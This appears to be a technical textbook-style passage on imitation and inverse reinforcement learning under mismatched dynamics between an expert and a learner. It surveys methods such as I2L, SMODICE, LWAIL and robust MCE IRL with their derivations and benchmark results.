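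Both scores can discard useful data. They compare the learner with the demonstration at the same moment, so a slower learner scores badly even if it follows the same path. On Gangwani and colleagues' grid, the expert advances one diagonal cell per step and the learner needs two steps to cover the same distance. The learner falls further behind and gets a low score, although the demonstration shows it where to go. The method of Cao and colleagues also gives all transitions in a demonstration the same score, so one movement the learner can't make lowers the weight of the whole demonstration. In the book task, the recorded arm might reach around an obstacle in a way that is impossible for the learner. The recording still shows where the book belongs, which may be most of the information IRL needs to infer the reward.

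The scores also miss the failures in the three-state example. When the expert's $a_1$ fails, the demonstration shows a move from $s_0$ to $s_2$. The learner can reproduce this move exactly with $a_2$, so the demonstration gets the highest score. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't handle demonstrations that are feasible but poor for the learner, which they expect when the demonstrator is more restricted than the learner. To address this, Cao and Sadigh add an optimality score based on each demonstration's return. They adjust the return for the starting state, since a car that starts next to its goal gets a higher return without driving any better. Their method doesn't need the reward function itself, but someone has to supply the returns, which isn't possible in many IRL problems.

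Selecting by outcome also causes a problem in random environments. Suppose the learner's $a_1$ fails 10 per cent of the time, just like the expert's, so there is no mismatch. Removing the failed recordings makes the expert appear never to fail. The learner can't match that, so MCE IRL will keep raising the reward of $s_1$ indefinitely.

Gangwani and colleagues keep all the demonstrations by scoring the learner's transitions instead of the expert's. They train a network on the expert's transitions to match the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights. The match is close near the training data and poor elsewhere, so the error indicates how far a new transition is from the expert's. In two simulated locomotion tasks, with 50 expert transitions for training, the score was close to 1 on those transitions and fell gradually as they added noise. A diagonal step by the expert that the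 learner can't copy therefore still raises the score of the nearest step the learner can make. The researchers use this score as the reward for an intermediate policy that guides the learner.

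## Matching the expert's states when its actions do not carry over

In the parking example, the recorded lever movements mislead a learner with the other gearbox, but the recorded positions still show where the car should end up. State-only imitation uses only the positions. The learner compares the states it reaches with those the expert reached, and finds by trial and error which of its own actions lead to the expert's states. If the states are few and $T_L$ is known, the linear program of the previous section gives the closest match directly. A robot with continuous joint angles and unknown dynamics needs approximate methods, which differ mainly in what they compare.

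### States or transitions

The simplest method is GAIL with the action deleted from the discriminator's input, which Gangwani and Peng (2020), in *State-Only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, call GAIL-S. In GAIfO, which Faraz Torabi and co-workers proposed in 2018, the discriminator takes two successive states, $D(s,s')$, and the learner matches the transition occupancy

$$\rho_\pi(s,s') = \sum_a \rho_\pi(s,a)\,T_L(s'|s,a).$$

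Matching transitions is stricter than matching states, because summing $\rho(s,s')$ over $s'$ gives the state occupancy. Suppose two drivers enter a roundabout at random points, and one circles clockwise and the other anticlockwise. Both spend equal time at every point, so their state occupancies are the same, but they share no transitions. If the true reward depends only on position, both drivers receive the same return. If it rewards driving in the correct direction, the learner must match transitions, or the state must include velocity.

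*Learning from Observation* reports that algorithms usually match transitions when the expert and the learner have the same dynamics, and states when they don't, since the learner may then be unable to follow the expert's sequence. For example, suppose an expert crosses a 5-by-5 grid diagonally, but learners can't move diagonally. One learner zigzags along the diagonal, visiting its five cells and four cells beside them. Another never leaves the starting corner. The table compares both with the expert, counting every visited cell and every step equally.

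| | Zigzag learner | Learner stuck in the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, states | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, transitions | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Wasserstein distance, states | 0.44 | 4 |
| Wasserstein distance, transitions | 1 | 8 |

Neither learner makes diagonal steps, so a good enough discriminator can perfectly separate the expert's transitions from either learner's. The divergence that GAIfO minimizes is then at its maximum of $\log 2$ for every policy, and the learner gets no signal that zigzagging is better than standing still. Gangwani and colleagues give this as the reason why transition matching fails under a mismatch. The Wasserstein distance in the last two rows is the smallest average distance one would have to move the learner's visits to match the expert's. It reflects how close the learner's transitions are to the expert's even if the two sets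 don't overlap.

Simulated robots have the same problem. The HalfCheetah, a running robot in the MuJoCo physics simulator, has a state of 17 numbers and only 6 motors. From any given state it can reach at most a six-dimensional set of next states, which generally won't include the next state of an expert under different gravity. GAIL-S can also be affected, because the 17 numbers include joint velocities. A heavier robot may never reach the expert's combinations of posture and speed, and the discriminator can use those combinations to tell the robot from the expert.

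### I2L: imitating the learner's own best attempts

AIRL can't drop the actions as GAIL can, because its discriminator $\exp f/(\exp f+\pi(a|s))$ contains the learner's probability of the recorded action. Gangwani and Peng's method, I2L (indirect imitation learning), keeps a small buffer of the learner's own trajectories that come closest to the expert's states, and uses AIRL to imitate them. The learner recorded those trajectories itself, so it has the actions and can carry them out.

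The derivation starts from the likelihood form of IRL, in which a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its total reward. (Gleave and Toyer's objection to this model concerns random environments, and the simulated robots are deterministic.) Up to constants, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho_E}[f(s,a)] - \log Z,$$

where $f$ is the learned reward and $Z$ is the normalizing constant. The first term needs the expert's actions. Assume that $f$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$, which means that it changes by at most $L$ times the distance between its inputs. For any two state-action pairs $x$ and $x'$,

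$$f(x') - f(x) \le L\,\|x'-x\|_1.$$

Now draw $x$ from the expert's occupancy $\rho_E$ and $x'$ from the buffer's, $\rho_B$, and average both sides. The inequality holds however one pairs the draws, so it holds for the pairing with the smallest average distance, and that average is the Wasserstein distance $W_1(\rho_E,\rho_B)$. Rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[f] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\rho_B}[f] - L\,W_1(\rho_E,\rho_B).$$

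The right-hand side has two parts that one can improve in turn: fit $f$ to the buffer, which AIRL can do, and move the buffer closer to the expert. For the second part, Gangwani and Peng train a critic, a network $g$ whose output may not change faster than its input, to find

$$W_1(\rho_E(s),\rho_B(s)) = \max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E}[g(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_B}[g(s)].$$

The critic $g$ gives high values to states that are more common in the expert's trajectories than in the buffer. A trajectory's score is the average of $g$ over its states.

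1. The learner collects new trajectories with its current policy.
2. The critic takes 20 gradient steps on the expert's states and the buffer's states.
3. The program rescores the five trajectories in the buffer and scores the new ones. A new trajectory replaces the lowest-scoring one in the buffer if its own score is higher.
4. The discriminator takes 5 gradient steps, with the buffer as expert data and the new trajectories as learner data.
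5. The policy improves on AIRL's usual reward, $f(s,a) - \log\pi(a|s)$, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one update.

In the parking example, a learner that starts by moving the lever at random parks about half the time. The critic scores the bay higher than the street, the buffer fills with trajectories in which the lever went down, and AIRL learns to push the lever down.

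The algorithm departs from the derivation in two ways. Gangwani and Peng ignore the buffer's effect on $\mathbb{E}_{\rho_B}[f]$ when they update the buffer, and their critic compares only states, whereas the bound uses the distance between state-action pairs. The distance between states is never larger, so subtracting it no longer guarantees a lower bound. Comparing only states is still an improvement when the dynamics differ, because a buffer close to the expert's state-action pairs in the parking example would contain the lever-up movements. Gangwani and Peng also checked how tight the bound was in practice, using separate experts trained in the learner's environment to obtain $\rho_E(s,a)$. The gap generally narrowed during training, which supports the method, but the check covers only the bound for an expert with the learner's own body.

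Gangwani and Peng tested I2L on four simulated walking and running robots. Each learner had one expert demonstration of 1,000 states. They changed one property of the learner's environment at a time, halving gravity, doubling the robot's density or tripling the friction in its joints. The table gives the average return per episode over 8 runs.

| | Expert | GAIL-S, no mismatch | GAIfO, no mismatch | I2L, no mismatch | GAIfO, half gravity | I2L, half gravity |
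|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 7,500 | 5,974 | 5,082 | 5,240 | 1,518 | 4,155 |
| Walker2d | 6,200 | 3,711 | 3,122 | 4,107 | 2,995 | 3,547 |
| Hopper | 3,700 | 2,130 | 2,121 | 2,751 | 1,683 | 2,566 |
| Ant | 4,800 | 3,217 | 3,452 | 3,320 | 594 | 1,617 |

Without a mismatch, I2L has no consistent advantage, as GAIL-S does better on HalfCheetah and GAIfO does better on Ant. When gravity is halved, GAIfO loses 70 per cent of its return on HalfCheetah and I2L loses 21 per cent. But on Walker2d GAIfO loses only 4 per cent while I2L loses 14 per cent, and on Ant both lose more than half. When density is doubled on HalfCheetah, GAIL-S gets a return of 923, I2L gets 3,975 and GAIfO gets −234. When friction is tripled on Hopper, GAIL-S gets 810 and I2L gets 2,084. GAIL and AIRL trained with the expert's actions also generally do worse than I2L, which fits the argument that actions recorded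 under other dynamics don't help.

The buffer's size mattered little in the one setting where Gangwani and Peng varied it, HalfCheetah at half gravity. A buffer of one trajectory worked well, and a buffer of 50 performed only slightly worse. But the method depends on the learner finding good trajectories by chance. If none of its early attempts comes near the expert's states, even the five best are bad, and AIRL learns to reproduce them.

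### An advisor for the expert's states

Gangwani and Peng returned to the problem in 2022 with Yuan Zhou, in the work on transition disparity that the grid example comes from. Instead of waiting for good trajectories to turn up, they train an extra policy, the advisor $\pi_a$, to answer a narrow question for each state in the demonstrations: which of the learner's actions leads closest to the expert's next state? The first version of the objective is

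$$\max_{\pi_a}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_a}\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T_L}\big[\log p_E(s'|s)\big],$$

where $p_E(s'|s)$ is the probability that the expert moves from $s$ to $s'$. If the learner can't reproduce the expert's transitions, $p_E(s'|s)$ is zero whatever the advisor does, so the objective is minus infinity for every advisor. Gangwani and colleagues therefore replace the logarithm with the score described in the previous section,

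$$r(s,s') = \exp\!\big(-\lambda\,\|f_{\theta}(s,s') - f_{\tilde\theta}(s,s')\|^2\big),$$

where $f_{\tilde\theta}$ is the fixed random network and $f_\theta$ the trained one. The score stays above zero for every transition, so it can still rank the learner's actions where the logarithm can't.

The learner then solves a maximum-entropy problem in which it matches its state-action occupancy to $\rho_E(s)\,\pi_a(a|s)$, the expert's states paired with the advisor's actions. The multipliers form a reward $f_\omega(s,a)$, as in MCE IRL. An exact match is still usually impossible, as on the grid, but the target now uses the learner's own actions, and through matching the learner learns to return to the diagonal after leaving it. The advisor never learns to do that because it trains only on the expert's states. In nine test cases, the advisor alone earned between 0.07 and 0.66 of the expert's return,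 and the learner earned between 0.50 and 0.84.

Training the advisor directly would mean resetting the robot to each of the expert's states in turn. To avoid this, Gangwani and colleagues reuse the learner's data and weight each transition by

$$\frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_\pi(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi_a(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}.$$

They estimate the first ratio with a classifier that separates the expert's states from the learner's, and compute the second from the two policies. The weights cannot correct for the difference in expert states the learner never gets near, because there is no data there to reweight.

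The experiments covered five robots, with the learner's mass doubled, its joint friction doubled or gravity halved. The expert data consisted of 50 transitions (1,000 for the Humanoid), and each result averages 6 runs. VAIL is a GAIL variant that matches states and limits how much information about them reaches the discriminator. In the last column, the learner trains with PPO on the true reward. All numbers are fractions of the return the expert earned in its own environment.

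| | GAIfO | VAIL | I2L | Advisor method | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, mass | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| HalfCheetah, friction | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| HalfCheetah, gravity | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Walker, mass | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Walker, friction | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 1.13 |
| Walker, gravity | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
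| Hopper, mass | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Hopper, friction | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Hopper, gravity | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Ant, mass | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 1.04 |
| Ant, friction | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| Ant, gravity | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| Humanoid, mass | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Humanoid, friction | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
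| Humanoid, gravity | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Averaged over the fifteen cases, GAIfO scores 0.42, VAIL 0.47, I2L 0.51 and the advisor method 0.56, against 0.78 for training on the true reward (last column). The ranking changes from case to case, and many differences are smaller than the spread between runs. Gangwani and colleagues conclude that a single approach may not be enough, and suggest combining I2L's buffer with the advisor. All four methods fail on the Ant with changed friction or gravity and on the heavy Humanoid, where training on the true reward scores between 0.48 and 0.83. On HalfCheetah with doubled mass, even training on the true reward scores only 0.67, so the advisor method's 0.57 is close to what PPO could achieve. The true-reward score isn't a strict ceiling, because an imitator beat it in a few cases.

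The table also weakens the case for I2L made two years earlier. On HalfCheetah at half gravity, I2L had earned 0.55 of the expert's return and GAIfO 0.20. In the 2022 experiments, I2L scored 0.48 and GAIfO 0.52. Gangwani and colleagues gave every method the same network design, discriminator gradient penalty and reinforcement learning algorithm, so GAIfO's earlier low score may have come partly from its implementation. The expert data also differed, so the cause is uncertain. Doubling the mass still sharply reduced GAIfO's return, and on Walker the advisor method's return fell more slowly than GAIfO's as the mismatch grew.

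An older approach, BCO, infers the expert's missing actions with an inverse dynamics model and then clones them. It scored below 0.15 in 12 of the 15 cases, but it got 0.73 on the heavy Ant, more than any other method in the table.

### Imitating from logged data alone

All of these methods need the learner to practise, which may be slow or dangerous on a real machine. Ma, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching*, match states using only a fixed log of the learner's past transitions, with occupancy $\rho_O$. Their method is SMODICE. It starts from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the learner's and the expert's state occupancies, the average of $\log(\rho_\pi/\rho_E)$ over the learner's states. Inserting $\rho_O$ splits this into two parts:

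$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_\pi(s)\,\|\,\rho_E(s)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\rho_O(s)}{\rho_E(s)}\Big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_\pi(s)\,\|\,\rho_O(s)\big).$$

Replacing the last term with the divergence between state-action occupancies can only increase the right-hand side, so minimizing the result minimizes an upper bound. That amounts to maximizing the reward

$$R(s) = \log\frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_O(s)}$$

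while paying a penalty for straying from the logged behaviour. A classifier trained to separate expert states from logged states supplies $R$. If $c(s)$ is its probability that $s$ came from the expert, then $R = \log c - \log(1-c)$. (The paper prints the best classifier with the two occupancies swapped, and anyone who combines that with its formula for $R$ gets a reward with the wrong sign.)

The remaining problem is to find the best occupancy $\mu(s,a)$ subject to the flow equations of the previous section. Attaching a multiplier $V(s)$ to the equation for each state and solving for $\mu$ gives, with the KL penalty,

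$$\frac{\mu(s,a)}{\rho_O(s,a)} \;\propto\; \exp\Big(R(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T_L(s'|s,a)V(s') - V(s)\Big).$$

The learner can fit $V$, which acts as a value function, from logged transitions alone. It then clones the logged actions, weighting each by the ratio so that actions leading toward the expert's states count for more. Each of the three steps (classifier, value function, cloning) finishes before the next begins. Ma and colleagues credit this with making training more stable than in methods that update policy and value together.

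The derivation assumes that the log contains every state the expert visits. This is a strong requirement under a dynamics mismatch, since the learner may be unable to reach some of those states. Ma and colleagues say that the method works in practice without full coverage.

Ma and colleagues tested three mismatched experts, with one state-only trajectory from each: a HalfCheetah with half the torso length, an Ant with shortened front legs, and a point moving through a maze that the learner had to cross as an Ant. The point and the Ant share only their position, so the classifier used only the horizontal coordinates. SMODICE learned to walk at expert level from the short-legged Ant, lost the least performance in the maze, and was the only method to make any progress with the short HalfCheetah. The two comparison methods, SAIL and ORIL, are also state-based, and they included only tasks that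 both could learn without a mismatch.

These results depend on what was in the logs. For the HalfCheetah and the Ant, Ma and colleagues mixed about a million random transitions with up to 200 trajectories from an expert in the learner's own, unmodified body. SMODICE's task was therefore to identify good behaviour already in the log, using a demonstration from a slightly different robot. A company with years of mixed driving data could realistically face this task, but it is easier than learning to walk from such a demonstration alone.

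### Distances that respect the dynamics

Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, object to the coverage assumption and return to the Wasserstein distance, which doesn't require it. They focus on how to measure the distance between two states. I2L's critic effectively uses straight-line distance, under which a car on the wrong side of a wall is close to the bay. The advisor has a similar weakness, since it picks the action with the nearest next state even if that state is a dead end.

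To get a better distance, they first record 10,000 pairs of successive states from a robot moving at random, one per cent of the data that the later training uses. From these they fit a function $V(s,s_+,z)$, the expected discounted number of visits to a state $s_+$ by an agent that starts in $s$ and is trying to reach $z$. They give it the form

$$V(s,s_+,z) = \phi(s)^{\top}\,T(z)\,\psi(s_+),$$

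with learned vectors $\phi(s)$ and $\psi(s_+)$ and a learned matrix $T(z)$ (unrelated to the transition dynamics). States from which the agent can reach similar places tend to get similar vectors $\phi(s)$. Neither actions nor rewards are necessary for this step. The researchers then freeze $\phi$ and train a critic $f(\phi(s),\phi(s'))$ to give high values to the learner's transitions and low values to the expert's, with a penalty that keeps its slope near 1. The learner's reward is $-f$, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1.

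Without a mismatch, the method, LWAIL, averaged 99 on four MuJoCo robots after a million steps, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert about 100. GAIfO averaged 39, and the best other state-only method averaged 93. The learned distance explains part of LWAIL's score, which fell to 74 without it. In a maze where the learner started from slightly shifted positions, removing the learned distance lowered the score from 143 to −17.

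LWAIL scores 90.4 on HalfCheetah when the expert has a normal torso, but 24.3 (standard deviation 4.5) when the expert is the short-torso HalfCheetah of Ma and colleagues, a drop of almost three quarters. Yang and colleagues compare this with scores taken from the SMODICE experiments: 23.2 (7.4) for SMODICE, 2.5 for ORIL and 0 for SAIL. They conclude that LWAIL outperforms the baselines and is robust to mismatched dynamics. But its lead over SMODICE is much smaller than either standard deviation, and LWAIL had a million steps of practice, whereas SMODICE learned only from logs.

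A second experiment was in effect another test under mismatch, since the researchers added random noise to the learner's actions but not to the expert's. With a noise standard deviation of 0.2, on actions between −1 and 1, the average score fell only from 96 to 92. At 0.5 it fell to 46, and the Ant scored below a random policy.

### Which methods leave a reward behind

Everything so far concerns behaviour under $T_L$. Finding a reward to use on a third machine requires examining what remains after training.

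| Method | What the learner matches | Reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL-S | The expert's states | Classifier output, relative to the current policy |
| GAIfO | The expert's transitions | Classifier output, relative to the current policy |
| I2L | State-action pairs in its own best trajectories | $f(s,a)$, tied to $T_L$ |
| Advisor method | The expert's states with the advisor's actions | $f_\omega(s,a)$, tied to $T_L$ |
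| SMODICE | The expert's states, near the logged behaviour | $R(s)$, fixed but relative to the log |
| LWAIL | The expert's transitions, in a learned space | Critic output, relative to the current policy |

GAIL's classifier gives no useful reward once the learner matches the expert, and the state-only versions have the same fault. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) proves that, for a transition-based method, the reward at the optimum is $\log\big(\rho_E(s,s')/\rho_\pi(s,s')\big)$, which is zero everywhere after a perfect match. *Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) presents a newer transition-based method whose reward also changes each time the policy does, so the algorithm must recompute it to convergence before every round of policy training. Yang and colleagues found that LWAIL's reward rises and falls with the true reward during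 training. That makes it a good training signal, but they didn't train a new agent on it in a changed environment.

I2L and the advisor method leave a function that is still informative at the end of training. In I2L this is AIRL's $f$, which now rewards copying the buffer's actions instead of the expert's, so it is a misleading reward for a third car with a different gearbox. Because the buffer and the learner share dynamics, an engineer could replace $f$ in I2L's AIRL step with the split form of Fu and colleagues. Under Fu and colleagues' conditions, $g(s)$ would then be a state-only reward that explains the buffer's behaviour. Gangwani and Peng did not try this.

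None of the six methods has been shown to produce a reward that can be reused in another environment. SMODICE's $R(s)$ looks like the best candidate, since it depends only on the state and stays fixed throughout, but a state can have a high $R$ simply because the log contains few visits to it. In the three-state example, the expert spends 0.81 of its time in the good state $s_1$ and 0.09 in the bad state $s_2$, which it enters by accident. If the learner's log comes from choosing actions at random, both states have occupancy 0.45, and $R$ is 0.59 for $s_1$ and −1.61 for $s_2$. If the log comes from a learner that chose the correct action 95% of the time, $R$ is −0.05 for $s_1$ and 0.69 for $s_2$. An agent that maximized this second reward in a new environment would head for the bad state.

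### Copying the expert's limits along with its goals

The main objection to matching states, as the three-state example shows, is that even a perfect match reproduces what the expert was able to do along with what it wanted. The approximate methods have the same fault. If I2L's buffer contains only successes, the critic rates $s_2$ above $s_1$, because the expert visits $s_2$ more often than the trajectories in the buffer do, so the next failed trajectory gets into the buffer. Given the log in which the learner failed 5 per cent of the time, SMODICE would produce a policy that fails about 9 per cent of the time. The learner's return would fall from 8.1 to 7.3, so it would do better to repeat its old behaviour than to imitate the expert.

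The locomotion experiments are consistent with this objection but can't settle it. In three rows of the large table (HalfCheetah and Walker with more friction, and the heavy Ant), training on the true reward earned more than the expert did. The best imitators in those rows got 0.82, 0.78 and 0.69. But no imitator earned as much as the expert in any row, even where the learner had no advantage over the expert, so ordinary training error may explain most of the gap.

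One option is to match only some of the state's coordinates. In the maze experiment, Ma and colleagues compared only positions, so the Ant had to follow the point's route but could move its legs in any way that worked. Leaving out velocities would also let a robot move faster than a slow expert. However, someone has to choose which coordinates to match, and that choice already contains part of the reward that IRL was supposed to find. If the two bodies share no obvious coordinates, as when a robot learns from video of a human hand, a common description has to be learned.

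Ma and colleagues also show that the learner does not need the expert's route. They give SMODICE only examples of successful final states, such as a kettle in the right place, and prove that matching these is equivalent to imitating an expert that can teleport to success in one step, which has no physical limits to copy. SMODICE did best in all four tasks of this kind and was the only method to solve the hardest, a microwave task. In the three-state example, listing only $s_1$ as a success removes the expert's accidents from the data. The drawbacks are that a person has to label the successes and that the data no longer show how to reach them.

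A third answer comes from the test in which the expert was an Ant with short front legs, where the learner still reached the level of an expert with normal legs. SMODICE's penalty kept the learner close to logged behaviour, which included good walking by an Ant with normal legs. A learner's own good data can therefore make up for an expert's limits, but only when such data already exist.

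## Training against the worst of a set of possible dynamics

A learner that matches the states the expert visited copies the expert's accidents as well as its goals. One remedy is to cause similar accidents while the learner trains to match the expert, then stop causing them after training. Robust MCE IRL, which Viano and colleagues developed alongside their analysis of the mismatch, works roughly this way. It requires the expert's state occupancy, a model of the learner's own environment, and a bound on how much the expert's environment differs from the learner's. It does not require simulating the expert's environment or returning to it after the demonstrations are recorded.

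### A set of dynamics around the learner's own

Ordinary reinforcement learning scores a policy by its return under one transition model. In a robust MDP, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it, the engineer specifies a set of models around a nominal one, and a policy's score is its return under the least favourable member of the set. Viano and colleagues put the learner's own dynamics at the centre and define

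$$\mathcal{T}_\alpha = \{\,\alpha T_L + (1-\alpha)\bar T \;:\; \bar T \text{ any transition dynamics}\,\}.$$

At each step, a member of this set follows the learner's dynamics $T_L$ with probability $\alpha$ and arbitrary dynamics with probability $1-\alpha$. The set contains only $T_L$ when $\alpha = 1$ and grows as $\alpha$ falls. Since $d_{\mathrm{dyn}}$ is at most 2, every member is within $2(1-\alpha)$ of $T_L$, which is 0.2 for $\alpha = 0.9$.

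The set contains all dynamics within that distance, as Viano and colleagues describe it, if $T_L$ is deterministic. A noisy $T_L$ makes the set smaller, because every member must give each next state at least $\alpha$ times the probability that $T_L$ gives it. In the braking example, suppose the learner is on the wet road, where 60 per cent of stops succeed, and the expert is on the dry one, where 90 per cent do. The distance is 0.6, which suggests that $\alpha = 0.7$ would be enough to include the expert's car. But every member of the set would then overshoot at least $0.7\times 0.4 = 28$ per cent of the time, and the expert's car overshoots only 10 per cent. The set includes the expert's car only if $\alpha$ is 0.25 or less. An engineer with estimates of both dynamics should therefore check the smallest ratio $T_E/T_L$ as well as the distance.

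### The max-min problem and its dual

Robust MCE IRL keeps the entropy problem of the standard method and adds a minimum over the set:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{T\in\mathcal{T}_\alpha}\; H_T(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho_{\pi,T}(s)=\rho_E(s)\ \text{ for all } s,$$

where $H_T(\pi)$ is the causal entropy of $\pi$ when it acts under $T$. Attaching a multiplier $\theta(s)$ to each constraint gives the dual problem,

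$$\min_\theta\;\max_\pi\;\min_{T\in\mathcal{T}_\alpha}\; H_T(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s\theta(s)\big(\rho_{\pi,T}(s)-\rho_E(s)\big).$$

As before, the multipliers act as a reward $r_\theta(s)=\theta(s)$. For a fixed $\theta$, the learner now maximizes reward plus entropy in the worst environment of the set.

Viano and colleagues argue that the robust problem has a unique solution. They pick one member of the set, apply the standard theory to it, and assume that every member passes their rank test for an exact match. This argument has a gap, because passing the rank test doesn't guarantee that a match exists. The three-state example below shows a second gap.

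### An opponent in place of the worst dynamics

The inner minimum ranges over environments that the learner can't enter. To get around this, Viano and colleagues borrow a construction from robust reinforcement learning by Chen Tessler and co-workers. The learner, now called the player, stays in its own environment, but an opponent with its own policy $\pi_{\mathrm{op}}$ takes over the choice of action with probability $1-\alpha$ at every step. If the player chooses $a$, the next state is then $s'$ with probability

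$$\alpha\, T_L(s'|s,a)+(1-\alpha)\sum_b \pi_{\mathrm{op}}(b|s)\,T_L(s'|s,b).$$

The player would experience the same dynamics if it acted alone in the member of $\mathcal{T}_\alpha$ whose arbitrary part is $\bar T(s'|s)=\sum_b\pi_{\mathrm{op}}(b|s)T_L(s'|s,b)$. Training against an interfering opponent therefore simulates training in a perturbed environment.

The opponent has only the learner's own actions to work with, and its choice can't depend on the player's. It can produce some members of the set and not others. A minimum over fewer environments can only be higher, so the replacement is an inequality:

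$$\max_\pi\min_{T\in\mathcal{T}_\alpha}\mathbb{E}[G\mid\pi,T]\;\le\;\max_\pi\min_{\pi_{\mathrm{op}}}\mathbb{E}[G\mid\alpha\pi+(1-\alpha)\pi_{\mathrm{op}},\,T_L],$$

where $G$ is the discounted reward $r_\theta$ plus the player's entropy. The algorithm solves the right-hand side, which is the easier problem for the player. In a grid, for example, the full set includes dynamics that throw the agent from any cell into the most dangerous one, while the opponent can only push it into a neighbouring cell.

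Leaving out such dynamics may be an advantage, since real machines can't jump across a room, but the expert's environment may also be left out. Viano and colleagues bound the difference between the two sides in their Theorem 7, but the bound is too large to be useful. With $\gamma = 0.9$, two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and a distance of 0.1 between the worst environments on the two sides, the bound is about 780, although the two values can't differ by more than about 27.

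### The algorithm

The algorithm takes the expert's occupancy $\rho_E$, the learner's dynamics $T_L$ and the opponent's strength $1-\alpha$.

1. Initialize the player's policy $\pi$, the opponent's policy $\pi_{\mathrm{op}}$ and the reward $\theta$.
2. Compute the state occupancy of the mixed policy $\alpha\pi+(1-\alpha)\pi_{\mathrm{op}}$ under $T_L$ by dynamic programming.
3. Subtract $\rho_E$ from it. This difference is the gradient, and the optimizer Adam takes one step against it, which raises the reward of states that the pair visits too rarely.
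4. Solve the game between player and opponent for the new reward, which gives a new $\pi$ and a new $\pi_{\mathrm{op}}$.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the quantities stop changing, then return the player's policy $\pi$ alone.

In step 2, the player and the opponent match the expert together. In step 5, the opponent is gone and the player has full control of its actions.

The game in step 4 has its own version of the soft Bellman equations. For player action $a$ and opponent action $b$,

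$$Q(s,a,b)=r_\theta(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[\alpha T_L(s'|s,a)+(1-\alpha)T_L(s'|s,b)\big]V(s'),$$

$$V(s)=\log\sum_a\exp\Big(\min_b Q(s,a,b)\Big).$$

After these have converged, the player chooses $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\min_b Q(s,a,b))$, and the opponent always takes its most harmful action, since it gets no entropy bonus. (The printed listing leaves out the exponential in the denominator of the player's policy, though the derivation has it.)

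The equations simplify further. The opponent's contribution to $Q$ doesn't depend on $a$, so

$$V(s)=r_\theta(s)+\gamma(1-\alpha)\min_b\sum_{s'}T_L(s'|s,b)V(s')+\log\sum_a\exp\Big(\gamma\alpha\sum_{s'}T_L(s'|s,a)V(s')\Big).$$

An implementation doesn't need a table of every pair of actions. It does one more minimization per state than standard MCE IRL, so robustness adds very little computation.

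Under a dynamics mismatch, the occupancy difference used as the gradient in step 3 is no longer the gradient of the likelihood of the recorded actions. Viano and colleagues justify using it with a different prediction loss. They consider a policy that reproduces the expert's states in the learner's environment, and measure how well the current soft-optimal policy predicts the first policy's actions. The gradient of this loss is the occupancy difference, and it is the same for every policy that reproduces the expert's states. The result requires that at least one such policy exists.

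### The three-state example, completed

In the three-state example, where the expert's $a_1$ fails 10 per cent of the time and the learner's never does, standard MCE IRL earns 7.2 of a possible 9. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the opponent plays $a_2$ in the starting state, which leads to $s_2$, so the player and opponent together enter $s_1$ with probability $0.9\,\pi(a_1)$. The expert entered $s_1$ with probability 0.9, so they match the expert only if $\pi(a_1)=1$. The opponent then causes all the failures, and the player earns 9 when acting alone.

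For a general failure rate $\epsilon$ and any $\alpha\ge 1-\epsilon$, the same calculation gives $\pi(a_1)=(1-\epsilon)/\alpha$ and a loss of

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{\alpha-(1-\epsilon)}{\alpha}.$$

| $\alpha$ | Opponent's strength | Player's probability of $a_1$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard MCE IRL) | 0 | 0.90 | 1.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.947 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

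Viano and colleagues' Theorem 4 gives the loss at the two ends of this table, which is zero at $\alpha=1-d_{\mathrm{dyn}}/2$ and $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}d_{\mathrm{dyn}}$ at $\alpha=1$. Training only approaches zero loss, because a soft-optimal player never chooses an action with certainty. The reward of $s_1$ must exceed that of $s_2$ by 0.57 for $\pi(a_1)=0.99$, and by 0.85 for $\pi(a_1)=0.999$. A stronger opponent does no harm here. At $\alpha=0.85$ the player and opponent together can't enter $s_1$ as often as the expert did, so the reward of $s_1$ rises without limit and the player still learns to choose $a_1$.

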